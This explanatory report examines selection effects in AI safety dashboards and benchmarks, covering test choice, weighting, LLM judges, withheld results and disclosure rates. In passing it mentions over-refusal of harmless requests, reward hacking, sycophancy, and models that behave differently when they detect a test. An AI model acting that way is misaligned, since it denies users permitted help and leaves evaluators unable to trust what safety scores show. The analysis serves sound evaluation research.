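# Selection Effects in AI Safety Dashboards and Aggregated Benchmark Reporting

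## What is an AI safety dashboard, and which choices shape what it shows?

An AI safety dashboard is a public page or report that displays safety indicators for several AI systems or companies, or for one of them over time. Universities, non-profit groups, industry consortia, governments and the developers of the systems all publish them. Most look like a league table or a school report. Each figure depends on decisions about which dangers to test for, which results to publish and how to combine many numbers into a few. Two careful people can make these decisions differently and rank different models first without either making a mistake.

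A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts, with a scoring rule, that testers use to compare AI models. For example, DualChem, which the company Scale AI released in October 2026 with a US government centre, contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve a harmless purpose or a dangerous one, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. An indicator is one measured quantity on a dashboard or in an index, such as a benchmark score or a judgement about a company's conduct. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) covers a single indicator of the second kind, with evidence on which outside testers got access to a model before its release and on what terms. Some of that evidence comes from a web page of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and is one of the companies under review. A composite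 index combines several indicators into one number.

Nearly every safety score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. A buyer wants to know how often a model will do harm in use, but testers can measure how often it fails on prompts they have prepared. In its July 2026 report on the GPT-Live voice models, OpenAI warned that its test results do not reflect failure rates in real usage, because it had deliberately made the tests difficult.

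A selection effect is a difference between what a display shows and what is true, caused by how someone chose the items to display. For example, a restaurant that frames its three best reviews gives passers-by too high an opinion of the food, even though the reviews are genuine.

### The kinds in use

The simplest kind of dashboard averages benchmark scores. For *HELM Safety*, a Stanford University project, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues tested 24 language models on five benchmarks for risks such as discrimination, fraud and harassment, and averaged the scores, with higher meaning safer. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, averages six tests for its Risk Index, where lower is safer. Kaiyom and colleagues wrote that their project cannot designate any model as safe because it does not cover all risks, whereas the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from late 2025, called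 the top-ranked model, Claude Opus 4.5, "the safest frontier model" based on its average score of 33.6.

Other publishers turn scores into grades. For its AILuminate benchmark, the industry consortium MLCommons tests chat systems across 12 hazard categories and gives each system one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, mostly by comparing it with a reference system. Peter Mattson of MLCommons wanted grades that "a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with", as he put it in AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024).

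Expert scorecards rate companies instead of models. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers read evidence on nine companies, sorted into 37 indicators and six domains. They gave letter grades, which the institute averaged. Some of the evidence is benchmark results, and the rest covers what companies promise and how they govern themselves.

Developers also publish their own displays. The basic document is the system card, in which a developer reports tests and safeguards for a model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 covers safeguards, honesty and sabotage, among other topics. Few buyers will read a whole system card, so the companies summarise. Anthropic (2026) condenses its assessments into "accessible highlights" on its Transparency Hub, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site collects system cards and their updates.

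New displays keep appearing, and they define safety differently. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the Chinese organisation Concordia AI tracks models from 15 developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI ranked four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably (a jailbreak is a prompt or trick that gets a model past its safeguards). According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a scheme in November 2026 for rating the jailbreaks themselves from low to critical. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) bases its grades on human rights, democracy, historical accuracy and avoiding socially harmful actions. The *Frontier Hazard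 Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan opened at the start of December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models.

### From a model's behaviour to a figure on a page

A dashboard's developers choose what to test. Kaiyom and colleagues drew their risk categories from AI developers' acceptable-use policies and then picked benchmarks to represent them. A survey they cite counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which evaluators had used only 12 on leading models by March 2024. The choice of tests can greatly affect the results. When MLCommons added jailbreak attempts to its ordinary AILuminate prompts, all but four of the 39 systems it tested got a lower grade.

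The next choice is what to publish. When OpenAI launched an earlier results page in 2025, it said it was sharing "a subset" of its safety evaluation results, according to the announcement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. Readers of such a page cannot know what the other results look like. Publishers can also withhold information other than scores. MLCommons released its 39 jailbreak results without naming the systems, so the results describe the field but can't help a reader choose between two products.

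A single test can produce several results, and the publisher must choose which run's result to report. A language model may answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Developers also update models without renaming them. Kaiyom and colleagues stressed that their score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was for the June 2024 version, since Anthropic had released another in October. In its May 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI compares the new model with the latest versions of older ones, and notes that the older models' figures may therefore differ slightly from those it published at their launch.

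The publisher then combines the results and must decide how much each one counts and whether a good score can offset a bad one. In the AI Safety Index, each reviewer chooses their own weights.

The last choice is how to display the results. EuroSafeAI, whose figures are preliminary, gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 an A for 81 points and Claude Opus 4.6 a B for 79, so a two-point gap appears as a full letter grade. On the front page of Gray Swan's tracker, the summary for Google's Gemini 4 Neon shows results for chemical misuse, biological misuse and reward hacking (cheating to complete a task). The nearby summary for Gemini 4 Hydrogen shows reward hacking, sycophancy and manipulative design, so a reader who compares the two is mostly comparing different tests.

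### A worked example

An invented example illustrates how much these choices affect what a dashboard shows. On three tests scored out of 100, where higher is safer, Model A scores 92 for refusing harmful requests, 88 for resisting jailbreaks and 54 for honesty under pressure. Model B scores 81, 72 and 72 on the same tests.

| How the publisher combines the scores | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
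| Mean of all three tests | 78 | 75 | A |
| Mean without the jailbreak test | 73 | 76.5 | B |
| Mean with the honesty test counted twice | 72 | 74.25 | B |
| Worst single score | 54 | 72 | B |

Every number in the table is correct. The plain mean puts A ahead because its two strong scores make up for the weak one, and they compensate less under each of the other three rules. It does not take a large change in weight to put B ahead. If the other two tests share the remaining weight equally, honesty only has to count for more than three sevenths of the total, about 43% instead of a third.

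Dropping the honesty test, by contrast, would leave A on 90 and B on 76.5, a far bigger lead than before. A publisher who sees the scores before settling the rules can therefore put either A or B first and give a respectable reason for it. There may be no neutral answer about which order is right. A firm that wants contracts summarised should probably worry about honesty, while one that opens a chatbot to the public has more reason to worry about jailbreaks.

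Real scores behave like this too. Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, with both the ordinary prompts and versions altered by an automated attack. On the ordinary prompts, GPT-4 Turbo came third with 0.898 and the small Llama 3 8B came sixth with 0.727. Under attack, Llama 3 8B scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo, 0.630 to 0.602. This small difference may well be chance, but the disappearance of GPT-4 Turbo's 17-point lead is much harder to attribute to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first both times, so the top of a ranking can stay the same while the middle changes.

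### Selection with and without intent

Suppose the developer of Model B left out the jailbreak test because it had seen the result, and an independent laboratory left out the same test for lack of money. Both publish 76.5 against 73. Readers come to believe the same thing in both cases, although only the developer has misled them. The reason for the omission matters for assigning blame and for choosing a remedy, since more money would help the laboratory but would not change the developer's behavior.

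Many of these choices have innocent causes. One is money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators under pressure from both the pace of new models and the soaring cost of computing. Another is that tests become too easy to show progress, which is why OpenAI introduced the harder set of prompts on which it reported results for GPT-5.5 Instant. That is sensible, but it interrupts the series of results for anyone tracking the models over several years. Some things are also easier to measure than others. The first version of AILuminate covers a single prompt and a single reply, so MLCommons excluded hazards such as bias that take a longer exchange to appear.

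Missing data can distort results the most, because the gaps are seldom random. HELM Safety uses language models to grade other language models' answers. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a grader on a weak model's HarmBench answers, it graded only 72.8% of them and tended to refuse to grade the harmful ones. If, for example, 40 of 100 answers were harmful and the grader skipped 27 of those 40, then 13 of the remaining 73 would be harmful. Ignoring the gaps would give a harm rate of 18% instead of the true 40%, and this error would favor worse models more. Kaiyom and colleagues noticed the problem and chose other graders.

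The AI Safety Index has a different kind of gap, in the company survey that the institute uses to supplement public evidence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that five of the nine companies completed it. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, and the last three were the only companies with failing grades. Perhaps not responding lowered their grades, or perhaps companies with little to report saw no point in answering, but we can't tell from the grades alone. Mistral separately complains that the institute's approach penalises developers who release their models openly and leave the safety controls to the customer.

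### Who relies on the result

MLCommons says AILuminate is for purchasers, standards bodies and policymakers, and at the benchmark's launch it presented the grades as something firms could use directly in their decisions, according to KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate, an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs*. Governments both read and publish safety results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents two years of the institute's own testing to officials, industry and the public. Developers also read their own figures. OpenAI has said that the evaluations on its 2025 results page also inform its model release decisions, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*.

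Most other people learn about a dashboard through the press. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), an AFP report of 8 July, reported that the new AI Safety Index ranked Anthropic first and that the industry was failing to meet existential threats. Axios gave the grades, a C+ for Anthropic and a C each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also reported how many companies had answered the survey and noted that several of the reviewers have prominently voiced concern about advanced AI.

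Coverage can be much thinner than that. The headline of Fakti.bg's December 2026 article *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also promised "the most honest ones". Its ranking came from one of Gray Swan's 17 benchmarks, the one for reward hacking, where OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Gray Swan had results on that benchmark for only 20 of the 78 models in its tracker. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes, as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports. The Fakti.bg article does mention, further down, that results vary with the type of test.

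Companies under review watch their scores because customers and reporters do, so publishing the scores can change how the companies behave. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. The institute encourages this by listing on its website ways each company could raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that he hopes for a "race to the top". The institute suggests that Mistral improve its weak benchmark performance, which Mistral could do either by making its models safer or by training them on material that resembles the tests. This is the worry behind Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models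 already "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn the test better than the skill. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data, and MLCommons holds back 12,000 of its prompts in each language for the official AILuminate test.

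## What do safety tests measure, and what do they leave out?

Most safety benchmarks, including HELM Safety and AILuminate, start with a list of dangers people have already thought of, then count bad answers. Anyone can repeat the count, which is a strength, but it is less clear how the count relates to harm.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They searched the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, plus a preprint library, for papers whose titles or abstracts paired "benchmark" with a word such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy". For each benchmark, they recorded which kind of risk it covers, how it turns failures into a number, and how its developers connect that number to anything outside the test. Two of them first tried the scheme on 10 benchmarks and discussed their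 disagreements. The whole team then divided up the benchmarks, and a second person checked each entry. After 160 benchmarks, the team found no new practices in further batches, but continued to 210 to make sure.

That stopping rule is good for finding which practices exist but less good for estimating how common they are. Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative, but the counts on the main points are so lopsided that a fair amount of miscoding would not change the overall findings.

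### Mostly dangers that people already know

To describe coverage, the team asked whether safety testers are aware of a risk and whether anyone understands it.

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Example of what they test |
|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | 170 | Toxic text, or a fixed list of jailbreak prompts |
| Anticipated but poorly understood | 33 | New jailbreaks that a program searches for automatically |
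| Understood elsewhere, overlooked in safety testing | 5 | Inputs unlike the model's training data |
| Unforeseen | 2 | Behaviour that appears only when several models interact |

Yu and colleagues argue that researchers can search for the unforeseen dangers in the last row through open-ended exploration, even if nobody can write a test for a danger before thinking of it. They say two groups have done this successfully. One had language models write large numbers of test questions, which revealed sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, among other behaviours. Sycophancy is now a familiar risk with tests of its own, so any newer benchmark for it would fall into the first row. The number in the last row will probably always be small, because once a search finds a risk, new tests for that risk no longer count there.

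The review found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks come with a statement of which risks they leave out, though a paragraph would be enough. It also found that 143 benchmarks test single exchanges, although people often use chatbots in long conversations, and that 186 use a fixed set of test items.

### From a failure rate to harm in use

The main or only result of 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%) is the proportion of answers that pass or fail. On these, a rude joke and usable instructions for a nerve agent can each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and developers justify the levels in just 14 of those, for example with earlier research or an industry standard. In the other 22, the levels come from the developers' own judgement or a language model's labels, or are not explained. Averaging the levels assumes that the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the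 step from 1 to 2, which is hard to know without a justification.

Pass rates also ignore how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests that are of this kind

The refusal rates come from the benchmark AIR-Bench 2024, and the shares come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot interactions. For Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, the formula gives the following.

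| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Requests not refused, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The model refuses requests for violent and sexual content at similar rates, but it lets through almost ten times as much sexual content because people ask for it much more often.

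These figures come from the paper's appendix. A shorter table in the main text contains an error that remains in the paper's third version. It pairs violence with a refusal rate of 0.806 and a result of 0.0115, and sexual content with 0.848 and 0.0012. From these rows, the formula would instead give about 0.0015 and 0.009. The appendix shows that somebody swapped the refusal rates and results of the two rows. The error doesn't affect the argument, but someone who read only the main table would conclude that violent content gets through far more often than sexual content, when the reverse is true.

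Yu and colleagues write that their correction preserves the ranking of models. It does so within a category, where every model's failure rate gets the same multiplier, but it can change the ranking by total failures. In their data, an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 63.5% of all the benchmark's prompts and GPT-4o refused 52.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo also refused more often in three of the four categories above, but it refused less sexual content (42.4% against 50.0%), which dominates real use. The calibrated failure frequencies for the four categories add up to 3.8% of all requests for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 3.4% for GPT-4o, so the order reverses.

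The correction also has weaknesses. WildChat's users may not resemble those of other services, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The formula also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses prompts written by researchers, but some models behave differently when they detect a test. Most importantly, a failure to refuse does not necessarily cause harm. Many of the 11,500 replies about sex may hurt nobody, while one of the 11 about self-harm could lead to a death.

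A full estimate needs a third factor, severity. Yu and colleagues include it when they estimate the annual cost of copyright claims against a chatbot platform that handles 3.65 million requests a year. They assume that about 1% of requests are jailbreak attempts, 0.6% of those succeed, about 0.2% of infringements lead to a lawsuit, and a typical award is $31,591. Multiplying these gives roughly $14,000 a year, which they round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. They offer the figure only as an illustration because the 1% covers all kinds of jailbreaks.

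The $31,591 award is also based on an average of the logarithms of past awards, which gives less weight to the few enormous ones, whereas an expected loss requires the ordinary average. If awards follow a lognormal distribution (a common model for amounts with a long upper tail) with the spread that the paper reports, the ordinary average is about 13 times higher and the yearly figure comes to around $180,000. Both calculations use the same 0.6% from the benchmark.

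Weighting by exposure can also mislead. The same team built a small benchmark of mental-health conversations with US teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both fell short of a good response 12.5% of the time. The team still estimated the potential burden of harm from GPT-5.6 Sol at about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, mainly because it put ChatGPT's reach among teenagers at 59% and Claude's at 3%. Since ChatGPT's reach was about 20 times Claude's but the estimated burden was only 14 times as large, GPT-5.6 Sol did around 30% better per conversation. The burden estimate would help a regulator decide where to look first, but a parent choosing between the two products should ignore it.

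An average over test items can make a model look better than it is in use, even if all its failures are equally severe. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Users likewise run into a model's large gaps more often than a count of the gaps would suggest. The argument is theoretical, with no data behind it, and it assumes that users can't see where the gaps are. Users who learn what a model does badly will presumably stop asking it to do that.

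### One attempt or a hundred

If a model gives a harmful answer in 1% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting at least one. A publisher could honestly report either the 1% rate per attempt, which makes the model sound fairly safe, or the 63% rate per determined attacker.

The 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose the 1% comes from one prompt in a set of 100 that always works, while the other 99 never do. An attacker who picks one prompt at random and repeats it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, but one who tries every prompt once is certain to succeed. Real attackers also learn from refusals, which helps them, and companies suspend accounts, which reduces the number of attempts. FAR.AI ranks models by the cost of a reliable jailbreak, which avoids some of these problems because that cost includes failed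 attempts.

Small tests cannot show that a model will resist a determined attacker who tries many times. To keep the chance of a success below 1% over 100 independent attempts, a model needs a failure rate of about 0.01% per attempt. If a model passes all of 300 randomly chosen prompts, its true failure rate could still be close to 1%, because a model with exactly that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% with the same confidence takes about 30,000 prompts with no failures. Yu and colleagues found statements about uncertainty for 94% of benchmarks, but these were typically disclaimers rather than calculated margins of error.

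### Who decides what counts as a failure

Somebody has to read the answers. With thousands of them, the reader is often another language model, which researchers call a judge. A judge makes two kinds of mistake, missing harmful answers and flagging harmless ones, and the rate that ends up on the dashboard mixes both:

reported rate = true rate × share of harmful answers caught + (1 − true rate) × share of harmless answers flagged

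A strict judge might catch 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, while a lenient judge might catch 70% and wrongly flag 1%.

| | True harm rate | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 2% | 6.7% | 2.4% |
| Model D | 20% | 22% | 14.8% |

Model C's rate almost triples when the judge changes, although its answers are the same. Under the strict judge, nearly three quarters of its supposed failures are false alarms. Model D is ten times as harmful as Model C, but the strict judge makes it look only about three times as harmful. These errors matter more as models get safer, because nearly all the answers the judge reads are then harmless.

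Both judges rank the two models in the right order, but they might not if their errors varied from model to model. This could happen if one model writes in a hedged style that the judge misclassifies as a refusal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reluctance to grade harmful answers for HELM Safety was an error of this sort.

In the teenage mental-health benchmark, the automated judge agreed exactly with an expert on 23 of 30 answers (77%). With so few answers, the true level of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 88%. They disagreed mainly where the expert saw a meaning behind the literal words. This weakness matters because in some prompts the imagined teenager deliberately only hints at the problem.

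Human experts do not provide a firm standard either. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One, who works on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggle to agree on what is harmful, and that his annotators needed group discussions and several rounds of labelling. He treated the disagreement as an obstacle, but another participant thought a benchmark should preserve it, since a stereotype that offends people in one country may mean little in another. Her approach seems right for stereotypes but riskier for topics such as overdose advice, where some answers are wrong.

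### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Even if the judge scores every answer correctly, a safety test may measure only the model's general ability instead of its safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to check this.

They began by collecting the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, into a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that no test would dominate because of its units.

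Next they computed the first principal component, the set of weights on the 12 tests that makes the models' weighted totals vary the most. This component captured 70.8% of the variance in the matrix, which means that models that do well on one of these tests mostly do well on the others. Each model's weighted total became its capability score, from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B down to −7.56 for a tiny version of Qwen 1.5.

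Finally, they compared the models' capability scores with their scores on each safety benchmark, reversing the safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. It is 1 when both scores rank the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For example, with five models, swapping two pairs of neighbours gives four differences of 1 and a correlation of 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

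| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
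| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The ability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked general ability at least as closely as a typical ability test does. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 0.40 as low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track ability, and that a company could therefore train a bigger model, watch its scores rise and announce progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

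The scoring rule can determine how closely a safety test tracks models' accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. Ren and colleagues scored models' calibration on the same test, MMLU, in two ways. The Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, and the root mean squared calibration error at only 0.20. The Brier score tracks accuracy so closely because it adds the squared calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A model that is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time but always claims 85% has a score of 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0575. Lower is better, so the second model gets the better score despite its worse calibration.

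BBQ, a test of social bias, has two sets of questions. Scores on the first set, which lacks the information needed for an answer, correlate with capability at −0.37, while scores on the second, which includes it, correlate at 0.77 because those questions are close to ordinary reading comprehension. BBQ's developers intended the second set as a point of comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on it as a safety measure, according to Ren and colleagues.

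### What the correlation can prove

When scores on a safety test correlate highly with general capability, people can mistake general progress for safety progress, but the property being tested can still matter for safety. For example, braking distance probably correlates with top speed across cars on sale, because faster cars tend to have better brakes, and brakes are still a safety feature. Similarly, if stronger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit whatever the cause.

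Ren and colleagues mostly make a narrower claim that this objection doesn't refute. They argue that if a problem shrinks as models grow, safety researchers might do better to work on one that doesn't. A buyer choosing between two finished products can reasonably ignore this advice about research priorities, but should still be careful about what the test covers. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise bad conduct, but a model that can do so may still behave badly. On MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, which measure behaviour, the stronger models tended to do worse.

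A low correlation with general ability doesn't make a test good, as Ren and colleagues point out. A test that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero. Strongly negative correlations also need careful interpretation. WMDP is a knowledge test with the scale reversed, so it tracks ability about as closely as QuALITY does. Stronger models look worse on it, which makes it of little use for safetywashing but also a poor measure of how careful a developer has been. A knowledgeable model with excellent safeguards may refuse to help with a weapon and still get a poor safety score for answering WMDP's multiple-choice questions correctly.

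The correlations are also imprecise. Even if the 26 models were independent, the 0.33 for Discrim-Eval would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.06 to 0.64, and eight of the models are different sizes of Qwen 1.5. The models also range in ability from those small enough for a phone to the largest open models of early 2024, and a wide range tends to strengthen correlations. Capability could be a much weaker predictor of scores on a test such as TruthfulQA among the leading models of one year, which are much closer in ability.

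### Newer evidence

No one uses those 26 models as a guide to the current state of AI. The closest follow-up is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). Among seven models, those that refused more harmful jobs in the AgentHarm benchmark seemed to be worse at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless in another benchmark, R-Judge, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. The first result was too weak to establish a trade-off, because with only seven models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level.

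The audit also ran a principal component analysis on safety and ability scores together. The first component explained 48.7% of the variance. On that component, R-Judge and a test of resistance to prompt injection had the same sign as the two measures of general ability, and AgentHarm had the opposite sign. AgentHarm's sign reversed when the auditors left out Meta's models, and they declined to infer any underlying safety factor, although the full-sample result would fit the older pattern, in which ability helps with some kinds of safety but not with refusing bad requests. The individual correlations from 2024 have therefore been neither clearly confirmed nor clearly refuted on the models of 2026, and it would be unwise to quote them as facts about those models.

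*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers 134 models and eight safety benchmarks, offers better evidence on whether safety is a single trait. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates a test-taker's ability from which questions they pass, accounting for how hard each question is and how well it separates strong from weak candidates. A single underlying ability explained 47% of the differences between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Reducing these eight benchmarks to one number therefore loses a good deal of information, and averaging adds further problems.

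One of the three abilities is strictness in refusing. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89, so a dashboard that includes both nearly counts one trait twice. Both correlated at around −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a dashboard without a test like OR-Bench-Hard rewards excessive caution. A test's name doesn't reliably show which other tests it belongs with. Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should decline, grouped with TruthfulQA rather than with the refusal tests.

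*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports a similar difficulty across 56 benchmarks. It uses a long-established method from psychology, under which two tests of the same trait should rank people in roughly the same order, and tests of different traits should not. Benchmarks of the same capability generally ranked models alike, but correlations among benchmarks labelled as tests of refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content varied widely and were often near zero or negative. A model could therefore score well in one dashboard's bias column and badly in another's without either publisher making a mistake.

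A concept such as bias may well have several dimensions, so the researchers do not blame poor test construction. The refusal results in the item response study suggest how a concept can have more than one dimension. A test that rewards refusing harmful requests and one that penalises refusing harmless ones could both be labelled "refusal", yet they would rank models in nearly opposite orders. Whether the fault lies with the tests or the concept, a dashboard's readers need to look at the prompts, because they can't tell from the column heading alone what a test measures.

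### How benchmark developers see their own tests

The people who build these benchmarks know about most of the problems. Li and colleagues interviewed five developers from industry and universities between November 2025 and January 2026, recruiting them mainly through professional contacts and social media. Five people cannot represent a field, and those who agree to talk about the flaws of benchmarks may be more critical than most. But the interviews do provide the developers' reasons, which a review of published papers can't.

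The participants thought benchmarks should measure progress, allow comparisons between models and help outsiders hold companies to account. Yet none of them used published benchmarks in their own evaluations. Those in industry described internal tests that draw on user logs, feedback and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Companies constantly adapt these tests but rarely share them, so outsiders rely on fixed public tests, which provide less relevant evidence. One participant suspected that some companies publish safety benchmarks as part of a public relations campaign.

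Participants often did not know whether anyone used their benchmarks. One had put his on a public platform and presented it at a conference, but never found out if other developers had adopted it. He had meant to keep improving it, but lost the incentive. Another had trouble getting new data. Four of the five had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to, though all of them could describe how a test goes out of date. This happens when new dangers appear, such as bad advice about weight-loss drugs, when models learn the published prompts, and when every model eventually scores so well that the results no longer separate them.

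The fifth does update his datasets regularly. He assumes that AI companies will train on any prompt as soon as he shares it, and he estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes.

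## Which safety results do developers publish?

The benchmark developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed pointed out that companies run more safety tests than outsiders see. Companies choose which results go into their system cards, so a dashboard built from published results reflects that selection.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), contains two tables that show which benchmark results developers reported for the same seven models from 2025. One lists nine benchmarks of capability, such as mathematics and programming. The other lists nine benchmarks of "responsible AI", a term that covers safety, bias and factual accuracy.

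| Model | Capability benchmarks (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |

Only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks. Gemini 3 has the largest gap, with results on eight capability benchmarks and no responsible-AI benchmarks. Grok 4.1 has no results in either table, so its developer, xAI, is missing capability results as well as safety results.

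Stanford HAI cautions that the laboratories also run internal evaluations and red-teaming but rarely report results on a common set of tests. An empty cell therefore doesn't mean that nobody tested. Developers already treat the nine capability benchmarks as a shared standard, so the capability table was likely to be fairly full. Safety has no such standard, and the nine tests in the safety table were chosen from hundreds. That table would be blank even if all seven developers published every score from nine excellent safety tests of their own. One of the chosen tests, MakeMePay, comes from OpenAI's own collection, but the company's GPT-5.2 has no tick for it. Developers also have a fair reason to skip WMDP, which tests a model's knowledge rather than its safeguards.

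The tables are good evidence that buyers can't compare these models on the safety results their developers publish, but much weaker evidence about how much testing goes on.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked whether each of 13 companies had tested its main model before release and published the results at the time of release. Any test counted, so the findings don't depend on a particular list of benchmarks. Twelve companies had done this for capabilities, all but the image-generation company Midjourney. Only four had done it for risks: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. This 3 to 1 ratio is smaller than Stanford's 7 to 1, but the gap is still large. Results published even a few weeks after release didn't count, so some of the other nine companies may have published risk results later.

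Companies also tend to publish scores without the materials others need to check them. Two of the 13 companies released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. Three gave evidence of how well their safeguards work. Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but no technical report. Its Llama 2 report specified which kinds of content the model should treat as harmful, but Wan and colleagues found no equivalent for Llama 4.

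### Is the industry disclosing less than before?

The Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 items it discloses, such as the size of its training data or its protection for whistleblowers. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Most of the fall in 2025 comes from a change in which companies the Index scored, but Stanford HAI reported it under the heading "AI companies grew less transparent this year".

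Nine companies appear in both of the last two editions, and their scores allow a rough breakdown.

| Group of companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 in 2024 | 58 |
| The nine that stayed, in 2024 | about 55 |
| The same nine in 2025 | 49 |
| All 13 in 2025 | 41 |

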